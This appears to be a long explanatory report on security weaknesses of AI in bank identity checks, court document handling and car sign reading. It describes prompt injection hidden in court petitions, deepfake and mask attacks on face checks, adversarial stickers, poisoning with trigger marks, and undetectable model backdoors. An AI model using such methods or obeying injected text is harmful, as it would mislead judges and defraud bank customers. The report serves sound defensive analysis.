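# Security Vulnerabilities of AI in Identity Verification, Court Decisions and Driving

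## Where AI decides identity, court cases and driving, and the security terms needed

Banks, courts and carmakers now use software trained on examples to check who people are, read legal documents and control vehicles. A bank's app compares a customer's face with the portrait on an identity card. A court's language model summarises a petition before the judge reads it, and a car's software detects the speed limit on a roadside sign. In each setting, someone outside the organisation supplies part of the software's input and sometimes gains from a wrong answer.

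Trained software has weaknesses that ordinary programs lack. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) contrasted systems whose rules a developer writes in readable form with systems such as neural networks. For a neural network, the developer chooses the training data, a learning algorithm and a target performance level, and training produces the model. The model may do very well on tests, but people usually cannot work out why it gave a particular answer, and formally proving that it behaves correctly is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

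### Opening a bank account with a selfie

A customer wants to open a bank account from home on a phone. The bank has never met this person, so it must carry out identity proofing, which means establishing who someone is when it first issues an account or credential. The app asks for a photograph of an identity card. Software checks whether the card looks genuine and extracts the name, date of birth and document number, which the bank can look up in official or commercial records. The app then asks for a selfie or a few seconds of video. A liveness check, known in standards as presentation attack detection, tries to tell a live person at the camera from a copy. A face-matching model converts the selfie and the card's portrait into two lists of numbers, computes how similar they are, and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. The bank then applies its rules to decide whether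 to open the account, refuse it or send the case to a member of staff.

Learned models decide whether the person is live and whether the faces match, and they usually do much of the document inspection. The record lookup is an ordinary database query. People choose the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate (the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly calls a match) but turns away honest customers more often.

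A fraudster controls the card, the face in front of the lens and the phone. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a fake to a real sensor, for example by holding a printed photograph of another person up to the camera. Media injection means bypassing the sensor and feeding false images or sound directly into the software. Playing a recorded clip in a video call in place of the live camera picture is a harmless form of the same substitution. The difference between the two attacks matters because a liveness check that looks for the texture of paper or the edge of a screen cannot detect an attack that uses no physical fake.

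*Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, sets out US federal guidance on identity proofing. NIST, the national standards institute that publishes the guidelines, completed the current revision in July 2025, the first major one since 2017, and added controls for injection attacks and forged media. NIST lists controls for each threat. Those for a stolen identity include a biometric comparison, presentation attack detection and a confirmation code sent to the applicant through a separate channel. Those for a forged document include inspecting the card's security features and checking its data against authoritative records. The AI's judgement about a face is therefore only one of several controls in the standard, and a bank that relies on the selfie alone omits the others.

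Once the account exists, the bank needs authentication, which means checking that a returning customer is the same person. Some banks let telephone customers log in by voice. The software compares the caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, but the caller controls all the sound on the line and can use a recording or synthetic imitation. Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into the handset is a presentation attack, while routing the audio file directly into the call is media injection.

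British law has required age checks on pornography sites since July 2025, and Australian law has required large social media platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. One common method estimates age from a selfie without asking for a name, so the software has no earlier picture to compare against. The person trying to fool the software may be an ordinary fourteen-year-old using their own phone.

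Banks and payment firms now routinely offer remote onboarding, the industry's name for opening accounts this way. It appeals to banks because they need fewer branches and clerks, and to customers because it saves them a trip.

### Filing a petition in a court that uses AI

Suppose a dismissed worker in Brazil sues for unpaid wages. The worker's lawyer uploads a petition and supporting documents as PDF files. The court's software extracts the text, using character recognition for scanned pages, and a classifier assigns the case a subject and a queue. A language model receives the court's standing instructions together with the petition's text and returns a summary and perhaps a draft ruling. An assistant or the judge edits the draft, and the judge signs it.

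The lawyer controls every word of the petition, and also parts of the file that human readers don't normally see, such as metadata, comments and invisible layers of text. Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white text to the white page of a CV, telling the employer's screening software to rank that applicant first. Language models are vulnerable to this because they process instructions and data in one stream of text, according to the *Nota Técnica* (2026), which Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), the body that oversees the administration of the courts, approved unanimously in June.

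CNJ says the possible effects in a court include a distorted summary, an omitted argument, an altered priority and an output that favours one side's position. Judges in Brazil and Connecticut have already imposed sanctions over filings that contained hidden instructions.

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the court uses the software for. If the software sorts cases, an injection can change which queue a case joins and how soon somebody looks at it. If it summarizes them, an injection can change what the judge knows before opening the file. Drafting gives an injection more influence, because the judge starts from the software's wording and needs a reason to depart from it. If the software decides the case, the manipulated output affects the litigant without a person checking it first.

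Brazilian courts do a lot of the first three. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts, with 92 in regular use and 38 in testing. Of the 157 projects, 128 started in 2024 or 2025. Courts could name up to five tasks per project, and they named summarising for 69 projects, classifying documents or cases for 59, generating text such as orders and judgments for 56, and triage and distribution of cases for 19. The survey's list of ten tasks does not include deciding a case.

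The labour courts use a drafting tool called Galileu. TRT-4, a regional labour court, announced training for first-instance judges and their assistants in using Galileu to draft judgments, with the stated aim of reducing the number of claims awaiting a decision. Reducing the backlog is the main motive across the country. Brazil has over 80 million pending cases, according to Academic Jobs' *Invisible AI Manipulation in Brazilian Courts Raises Judiciary Concerns*. Faster proceedings was the most common aim in the CNJ survey, listed for 105 projects, compared with 51 for better decisions and 16 for more uniform case law.

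In that survey, the courts rated 108 projects low risk and six high risk, and had yet to assess 40. Six months later, CNJ warned that formally assuring that humans make the decisions does not solve the problem. It argued that judges and staff can supervise a tool only if it gives them the technical means: logs, indications of where each statement came from, and separation of suspicious content. This seems right, because a judge who only has time to read a summary of the petition cannot notice what the summary leaves out.

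Reports of software that decides cases need more care. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), relaying an article in *Wired*, reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design an AI judge for small claims, with a human judge able to revise its decisions. The story still circulates, but the ministry called it misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and said that no such project, or even ambition, had existed in the public sector. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure with few defined steps that handles about half of Estonia's civil cases. Its machine-learning projects at that time were for transcribing hearings and anonymising decisions. It has since moved toward using AI for drafting. In *Towards fully digital courts with AI*,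 slides by an adviser in the ministry's courts division, Lauri listed initial drafts of judgments as part of the next step.

Kazakhstan has come closer to automatic rulings in one narrow class of case. Since August 2024, the electronic record of an uncontested administrative offence automatically becomes a draft ruling for a judge to sign, according to an article published by Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria. The record's fixed format makes this possible. Such a conversion can run on written rules, without a learned model that an attacker could deceive, so it belongs in a different category from a language model that reads free text.

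Private arbitration has gone furthest towards machine-drafted outcomes in contested disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party construction disputes argued only on paper, where both parties agree to use it. The association trained the tool on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process, which now also covers commercial cases. The AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so only the arbitrator could catch an instruction in one side's documents that skewed the analysis but left the summaries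 intact.

The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's note from May, repeated those percentages but said the tool had not issued an award as of March. Until the association publishes results from completed cases, the percentages are better read as a forecast. How far an arbitrator may rely on such a draft is also unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

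Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, is the most prominent advocate of going further. In a speech on 30 April 2026, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*, Vos predicted that programs would be able to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges" and said that basic economics made machine involvement inevitable. The text from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) is more tentative about how far the practice will extend, and it names China, Brazil and Argentina as places where AI already informs judges extensively. Vos's favourite example, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, is an injured claimant who might prefer an AI's figure for damages now to a nearly identical figure from a judge in two years.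 He would allow arbitration decisions made wholly by machine because the parties consent, but he conceded in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AI in Arbitration* that litigants in court might justly claim a constitutional right to a human judge.

### Reading a speed sign

A car approaches a 50 speed limit sign. A forward-facing camera records the scene, and a learned model finds the sign in the image. The same model or a second one classifies the sign, for instance as "limit 50", and scores how well it fits that class. The car's other software may compare this with the limit stored in a digital map. It then displays the limit, warns the driver or adjusts the speed.

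The attacker here has no access to the car but can change the sign's surface, the objects near it, or the light that falls on it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. Spammers have long done this by misspelling a few words to get messages past filters. On a sign, the alteration might be a few stickers that a human driver would ignore.

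Berghoff and colleagues also described poisoning attacks, which happen earlier, during training. In their running example of traffic signs, an attacker adds manipulated pictures to the training data so that the finished model reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads those with a chosen mark. For instance, it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100. Normal tests would not reveal the fault because their pictures contain no sticky notes.

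Model-level success means fooling the learned component alone, and system-level success means changing what the whole product does. If a car's camera misreads a speed limit sign as 100 but the map lists 50, a cautious program may keep to 50, so the attack fools the model without changing how the car drives. Similarly, an attacker at a bank may fool the face-matching model and still fail the record lookup.

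Most cars on the road that use such models offer driver assistance. The car may keep its lane and following distance or show the speed limit, but a human must watch the road and take over when the software errs. All new cars in the European Union have had to carry some form of speed assistance since July 2024, and many of these systems read signs by camera. Driverless services, such as those Waymo has run commercially in the United States and Baidu in China, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck, but they are not standing by to brake. An attentive driver would correct a misreading in a second, but in a driverless car any correction has to come from the software.

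Developers' main argument for removing the driver is that it would reduce crashes, since software does not get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Driver assistance has the same aim on a more modest scale and keeps the human as a second check. That check is weaker if months of correct readings have taught the driver to stop looking.

### Average accuracy and an opponent's choice

Crashes per million miles, agreement with human judges and false match rates are all averages over inputs from ordinary use. The sceptics' first objection is that these averages are weak evidence of how a system will perform on inputs an attacker has chosen.

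In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) defined safety as concerning unintended failure and security as concerning deliberate attack, so a car might be safe in normal traffic and still insecure. They illustrated the difference with an older example from data transmission. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise on the line has changed a few characters. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, a similar number whose computation requires a secret key that only the sender and recipient hold.

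Let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the right answer. Accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y* when *x* is drawn at random from honest use. Security against tampering requires that *f*(*x′*) = *y* for every altered input *x′* that the attacker can produce. A model can be right 99.9 per cent of the time in honest use and still fail the security requirement, because the attacker needs only one input that the model gets wrong and can use it repeatedly.

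A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a face matcher has a false match rate of one in 100,000, so a stranger showing their own face has almost no chance of passing as a given customer. Suppose also that a particular kind of mask gets past the matcher one time in five. If the tries are independent, an attacker with five of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The false match rate is still one in 100,000, because it doesn't measure attacks with masks.

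Testers therefore report a separate attack acceptance rate, the share of attacks that get through. Standards call this rate APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) for the liveness check alone and IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) for the whole system, including the face match. Both rates apply only to the kinds of attack tested. Testers also need to report the genuine rejection rate, the share of honest users wrongly turned away, because a check that refused everybody would have an attack acceptance rate of zero. For a liveness check, standards call the genuine rejection rate BPCER.

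Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people can be deceived too, and Berghoff and colleagues themselves compared the unpredictability of neural networks with that of human perception and memory. Most inputs are also honest, so better average accuracy is a real benefit. The strength of this argument depends on who has a motive to cheat. Few people want a stranger's car to misread a sign. Banks face a small minority of fraudsters, who repeat whatever worked last time. In litigation, almost every document comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, so accuracy on honest inputs should be least reassuring in courts. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, Vos's reasons for caution include the finality of court decisions and the limits of machine empathy. Both matter, but resolving them would not prevent one of the parties from controlling the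 content of a summary the judge reads.

### Conventional secure design

Conventional secure design, which predates learned models, relies on secret keys, written specifications, separated privileges and checks that people can inspect. A bank card uses most of these. Its chip holds a key and uses it to compute a reply to a fresh challenge from the bank, so a thief who knows the whole method but lacks the key cannot produce the reply. The specification states which replies the bank must accept, so an engineer can compare the program with it line by line. Separated privileges mean that each part of a system can do only what its job requires. The shop's terminal can request a payment but cannot change the customer's balance, however badly someone has tampered with it. Passkeys and signed digital credentials apply the same approach to logging in and proving identity.

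Such design can fail when programmers make mistakes, thieves steal keys, or a specification omits a case that matters. But an engineer can usually find and repair the fault, and the repair holds for every input of that kind. Its limited scope is harder to overcome. A face contains no secret, since anyone can photograph it. An ordinary road sign carries no signature that a car could verify. A signature on a petition can show which lawyer filed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the text contains instructions to a machine.

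## What can be proved about cryptographic keys, specified programs and learned models

Engineers can estimate how much computation an attacker would need to forge a bank card's signature. For a few small programs, including an operating system kernel, they have a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every possible input. For a face matcher, they have only an error rate measured on a sample of attacks, and a new attack may differ from those in the sample.

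### What it costs to forge a signature

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, producing a valid signature on a new message should be infeasible. Cryptographers measure this difficulty by the number of operations in the best known attack. For P-256, a widely used elliptic curve with 256-bit keys, the best published attack takes about √2²⁵⁶ = 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about eleven trillion years.

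That figure assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. For many schemes, cryptographers have proved a reduction: anyone who could forge signatures efficiently could also solve that problem efficiently. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The evidence that it is hard is that capable people have looked for a fast solution for decades and published none.

In 2026 AI models joined the search. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic's model found an unexploited symmetry in the scheme's mathematics, which reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*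 (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme. The same model also made the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still impractical, since it covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Neither result affected a deployed system.

Anthropic's next results, quantum algorithms for lattice problems, came closer to schemes in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standards for exchanging keys and signing messages in ways that should resist quantum computers, are based on lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained that the speed-up appears only for structured lattices of extremely large degree. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, so the algorithms do not break them.

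On 2 December, however, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They also said that the lattice papers were unrelated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, had connected those papers with the NSA's advice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quoted the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who called the discovery new and valid but saw no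 immediate threat.

Outsiders have had to infer which algorithms are weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the wording of the official documents that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA, an older scheme, might serve for a time. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both are affected. The best public evidence is the plan in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) for the Chrome browser to stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, from 15 March 2027. This could put warning pages in front of working websites, a risk Google would be unlikely to take over a minor flaw.

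int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) pointed out that the size of the loss is not public. The computer imagined above would need 40,000 years for an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but two weeks for one that took 2⁸⁰. Until someone publishes it, 2¹²⁸ steps is no longer a safe estimate for breaking P-256, which most passkeys use. ML-DSA was designed for at least that level of security, and nothing disclosed so far contradicts that.

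Organisations repair this by replacing the algorithm and the keys, which is laborious but familiar. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that AI could not have become good at this work at a better time, because the world was already changing algorithms. Green said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems together.

### A kernel that provably matches its specification

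The kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the 8,700 lines of C in one small kernel do what a specification requires. The specification describes each operation mathematically, such as how the record of permissions changes when one program gives another access to a block of memory. The computer-checked proof establishes refinement, meaning that the specification allows everything the C code does, for any sequence of calls. Therefore no call, however malformed, can crash the kernel or make it write past the end of a buffer. Later proofs showed that a kernel meeting the specification stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission.

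If the assumptions hold, a hostile call will fail however many times an attacker repeats it. In 2009 those assumptions included that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. The project took roughly 20 person-years, including developing tools, and it was possible because people could write down in full what a kernel should do.

### Ten tries at a 7 per cent error rate

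Testers of a face check have no theorem of this kind and can only measure how often attacks succeed. If none of 150 attacks succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 2 per cent.

NIST's identity guidelines set a ceiling of 7 per cent on the attack acceptance rate for the whole system (IAPAR). At that rate, if tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). If a signature scheme really takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break, an attacker who performs 2⁸⁰ has done about one part in 280 trillion of the expected work. The defender can also double the attacker's work by adding a bit or two to the key, but nobody knows of a comparable adjustment for a face matcher.

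A rate limit of three tries per account reduces the attacker's chance to 20 per cent. But a fraudster with the stolen details of 1,000 people can try each account once and expect 70 successes without reaching the limit. The bank also has to look for repetition across accounts, such as the same device or the same face.

In practice, repeated attacks on a face check are seldom independent, because the same mask in the same light tends to produce the same result. The table shows three hypothetical face checks, each with an average attack acceptance rate (IAPAR) of 7 per cent. The attacker picks one kind of mask at random and keeps using it.

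| Number of tries | Every try independent | One kind of mask in five passes 35% of the time, the others never | 7% of kinds always pass, the others never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| 10 | 52% | 20% | 7% |
| 50 | 97% | 20% | 7% |

The last column may be the worst for the bank, even though it looks the best, because in it a kind of mask that has passed once will always pass. A fraudster can open an account in their own name, find out which kind works, and then need only one try on the victim's account, where the limit doesn't count the earlier attempts. Attackers who learn from each refusal also raise their success rate as they go, so a rate measured with a fixed set of masks will understate theirs.

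### Adversarial examples and certified radii

To prove that a model resists tampering, researchers must specify exactly which alterations it must resist. Suppose a classifier *f* correctly labels an image *x* as *y*, and changes to the image are limited to size ε. An adversarial example is an image *x* + δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. In a targeted attack, *f*(*x* + δ) must equal a particular wrong label *t*.

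Researchers usually choose ε so that a person would still give the image the label *y*. They also choose how to measure the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, so it suits stickers, which alter a few pixels a lot.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an input can fool a model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and all the weights have the same magnitude *m*. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight changes the score by ε*mn*. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by only ε*m*√*n*, because most of the effects cancel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528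 values, so the attacker's change has about 388 times the effect of the noise. Many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so a model can cope well with random camera noise and still be easy to fool with deliberate changes of the same size.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that checking whether an adversarial example exists near a given image is NP-complete for a common type of network, so the known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

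Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way around this that needs no knowledge of the network's insides. They replaced *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. To classify an image, *g* adds random normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the answer of *f*, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose class A comes up with probability at least *pA* and every other class with probability at most *pB*. Then *g* returns A for every image within L2 distance *R* of the original, where

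*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula works because the cloud of noisy copies around the original image overlaps the cloud around the image moved by δ, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies that *f* labels A from the rest. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the runner-up's probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two are equal when ‖δ‖ = *R*.

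With σ = 0.5 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, moves each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

A sticker concentrates its change in one place. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, already outside the radius. If a sticker covers 2 per cent of the image and shifts every value there by half the scale, the change has an L2 size of about 27. The smoothed model may still recognise the sign, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

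Certification has improved since 2019. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' model was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71 per cent by first cleaning the noisy images with an image-generating model. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends against stickers by covering different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one cover hides the sticker, and comparing the model's answers. It certified 62 per cent of ImageNet images against one square patch occupying 2 per cent of the image, placed anywhere. For text, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) deletes words from a request in many combinations and runs a harmfulness filter on each version.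 If the filter catches the original harmful request, an attacker cannot hide it by adding a limited number of words. The guarantee does not cover requests the filter misses, and the filter has a measured error rate.

In 2026, as in 2019, a certificate of this kind covers one input and a set of changes fixed in advance. That set may not include a second sticker or a larger one. Most defences have no certificate. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that an adaptive attacker may get around any single published defence, and they recommended combining several measures at different levels.

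### Why a stop sign has no specification

A robustness certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, not that it is right. If *f* mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, smoothing can certify that wrong answer.

To prove that a model recognizes stop signs correctly, an engineer would need a formula that picks out exactly those arrays of pixel values that show one. Traffic regulations specify the physical sign's shape and color, but not how it looks at dusk, at an angle, or with snow on it and a branch in front. Developers instead collect pictures and ask people to label them. The labels give the correct answer only for those pictures. Training determines how the model classifies all others, by criteria that nobody wrote down.

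In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) described this as a problem of open environments, where nobody can list every set of conditions and define the right behaviour for each. They noted that current safety certification requires a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. Their running example is automatic emergency braking. Let *S* be the set of known safe states, described by the positions and speeds of the car and the objects around it. The braking function *EB* must satisfy *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking from a safe state always leaves the car in a safe state. An engineer can try to prove this with ordinary mechanics, but the positions and speeds come from a learned model. If that model misses a cyclist, the proof doesn't show that braking is safe for that cyclist.

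Rueß and Burton counted ethical judgement among the properties that nobody can specify, and whether a ruling is just is a clear example. Some parts of a judge's work do have specifications, such as checking whether a party filed an appeal in time or calculating interest on unpaid wages, and an engineer could verify a program that does them. But two competent judges may disagree about whether an employer had good cause to dismiss someone without either having made an error that a third could demonstrate. Developers can measure how often a model agrees with past rulings, but this assumes those rulings were correct, and a party who appeals is arguing that one of them was not.

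### Why language models follow instructions in a petition

A language model takes in text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. Developers place markers around the court's instructions and around the petition, and train the model to favour the instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's learned preference for the instructions sometimes fails. Prompt injection is possible because no component of the model prevents text in the petition from acting as a command.

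Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix reliably. Some websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a database command, so visitors could write their own commands. With parameterised queries, the database fixes the structure of the command first and receives the visitor's text separately, as data, so nothing in the text can change the command. Britain's NCSC (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warned that there is no equivalent fix inside a language model. Designers can still limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

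Filtering the petition is also harder than it sounds. Software can recognise a database command by its grammar, but a petition consists largely of requests in ordinary language, such as to admit a document, disregard a witness or order payment. The same words, such as "The court should give no weight to the employer's records", can be legitimate advocacy when addressed to the judge and an attack when addressed to the summarising software. White text on a white page reveals an attack, but an instruction written as argument need not be hidden.

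### Backdoors that testing cannot find

So far the attacker has controlled only the input. A bank or court that buys a model also has to trust whoever trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) studied how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor, which lets someone with a secret key get whatever answer they want by slightly changing any input.

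Their first construction assumes only that a secure digital signature scheme exists. The trainer takes an honest model and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input. The altered model gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is present and the honest model's answer otherwise. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing one doctored input does not enable anyone to make another. The weaknesses disclosed in December do not break this construction, because the trainer can choose a signature scheme they do not affect.

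An inspector who could read the model's code might notice the signature check. The second construction withstands inspection, but the proof covers only simple kinds of model. One of these is random Fourier features, a method that draws many random wave-like functions and learns how to weight them. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training procedure, and alters only the random draws. Telling these draws from honest ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so even an inspector with the training data and every number in the finished model would fail to detect the change. The proof does not cover the large networks that read petitions or drive cars, and it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a model in this way.

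The theorem makes it hard to certify robustness by testing, because a model in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from a robust one under any feasible test. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier from the model, adding noise to its inputs. The guarantee holds for any original model *f*, even one with a backdoor, so an attacker's key cannot change the new classifier's output if it alters the input by less than the certified radius. Against changes that small, a buyer who cannot trust the trainer therefore gains more from smoothing the model than from testing it longer.

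### Proofs also stop at the edge of their model

Defenders of learned systems can fairly reply that a proof covers only a mathematical model of the world, and that conventional systems also fail outside that model. P-256 is the latest of many examples, if the inferences about it are right.

Researchers had proved that the procedure a Wi-Fi device and a router use to agree on a key keeps that key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption enough to expose traffic. The proof was sound, but it did not cover when a device installs the key. The Meltdown flaw, made public in 2018, let programs on many Intel processors read memory they were not allowed to access. The proofs for the seL4 kernel assume that the processor prevents this, so the kernel's developers had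 to add a defence.

AI is now finding many gaps of this sort. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, set AI agents to attack published cryptographic designs, and eight of the designs failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a voting protocol meant to prevent voters from proving how they had voted. In each case the fault was in the design, while the underlying mathematical problem remained hard. Computer-checked proofs leave a similar gap, because their value depends heavily on how someone has worded the theorem, which human experts often have to check (Cryptography Engineering, *some notes about anthropics new results*, 2026).

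The reply shows that a system is proved secure only under certain assumptions. Attacks outside those assumptions are harder to find for cryptographic protocols and specified programs than for learned models. The gap in the Wi-Fi proof went unnoticed for more than a decade, and the Meltdown flaw in processors for about twenty years, whereas the smoothing certificate never covered an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign. The Wi-Fi repair also holds whatever messages arrive, but a developer who retrains a sign reader on pictures of stickers has to measure its error rate again, against attackers who will by then have moved on to other stickers.

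## Laboratory attacks on face, voice and document checks

Most evidence on how identity checks fail comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers make fakes, submit them and count how many the software accepts. Many of these experiments test only one part of a check, so an acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows which part the fakes had to pass.

### The stages of a check

A selfie check at a bank, like a voice login, consists of capture, a liveness check and a comparison of two lists of numbers, known as templates. The stored template comes from the passport portrait or an earlier recording of the customer's voice. If *u* and *v* are the two templates, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

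*s* = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖).

The score *s* is 1 for identical templates and usually near 0 for two unrelated people. The system reports a match if *s* reaches a threshold τ.

| Stage | What the system does | Attacks aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Records a face, voice or document | Media injection, which replaces the recording |
| Liveness check | Tries to tell a live person from a copy | Photos, masks, a cloned voice played aloud |
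| Comparison | Scores the sample against the stored template | Patterned glasses, cloned voices, faces built to match many people |
| Stored template | Supplies the face or voice to compare with | Morphed passport photos, forged documents |
| Threshold | Turns the score into yes or no | Repeated tries until one scores high enough |

Some liveness software works from the image alone. Other kinds ask the user to blink or turn their head, or use extra sensors, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST test of such software (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). The academic experiments on faces described here used image-only liveness software or none.

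### Patterned glasses and reflected faces

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known attack on the comparison stage. The researchers printed coloured patterns on spectacle frames and wore them in front of a camera. One of them, a man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of the images, but another impersonation worked in only 16 per cent. The researchers had complete access to the recognition networks and used it to compute the patterns. Those networks also had an easier task than a bank's software, since they picked the most likely name from a fixed list of 10 or 143 people.

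In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) reflected a picture of one person's face over another's, so that the camera recorded a blend of the two. The attack needed no access to the model. They tested it with 100 identities against five open-source face matchers, three liveness checks and four morph detectors. It fooled all of them to some degree, though its success rate varied by model.

The results are a poor guide to products for two reasons. First, the matchers ran at a false match rate of 1 or 5 per cent, whereas NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, sets it at one in 10,000. Second, no live people took part, and the "genuine" faces were photos on a laptop screen. A good liveness check should reject such photos, but the three in this study accepted more than 93 per cent of them.

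### Faces built to match many people

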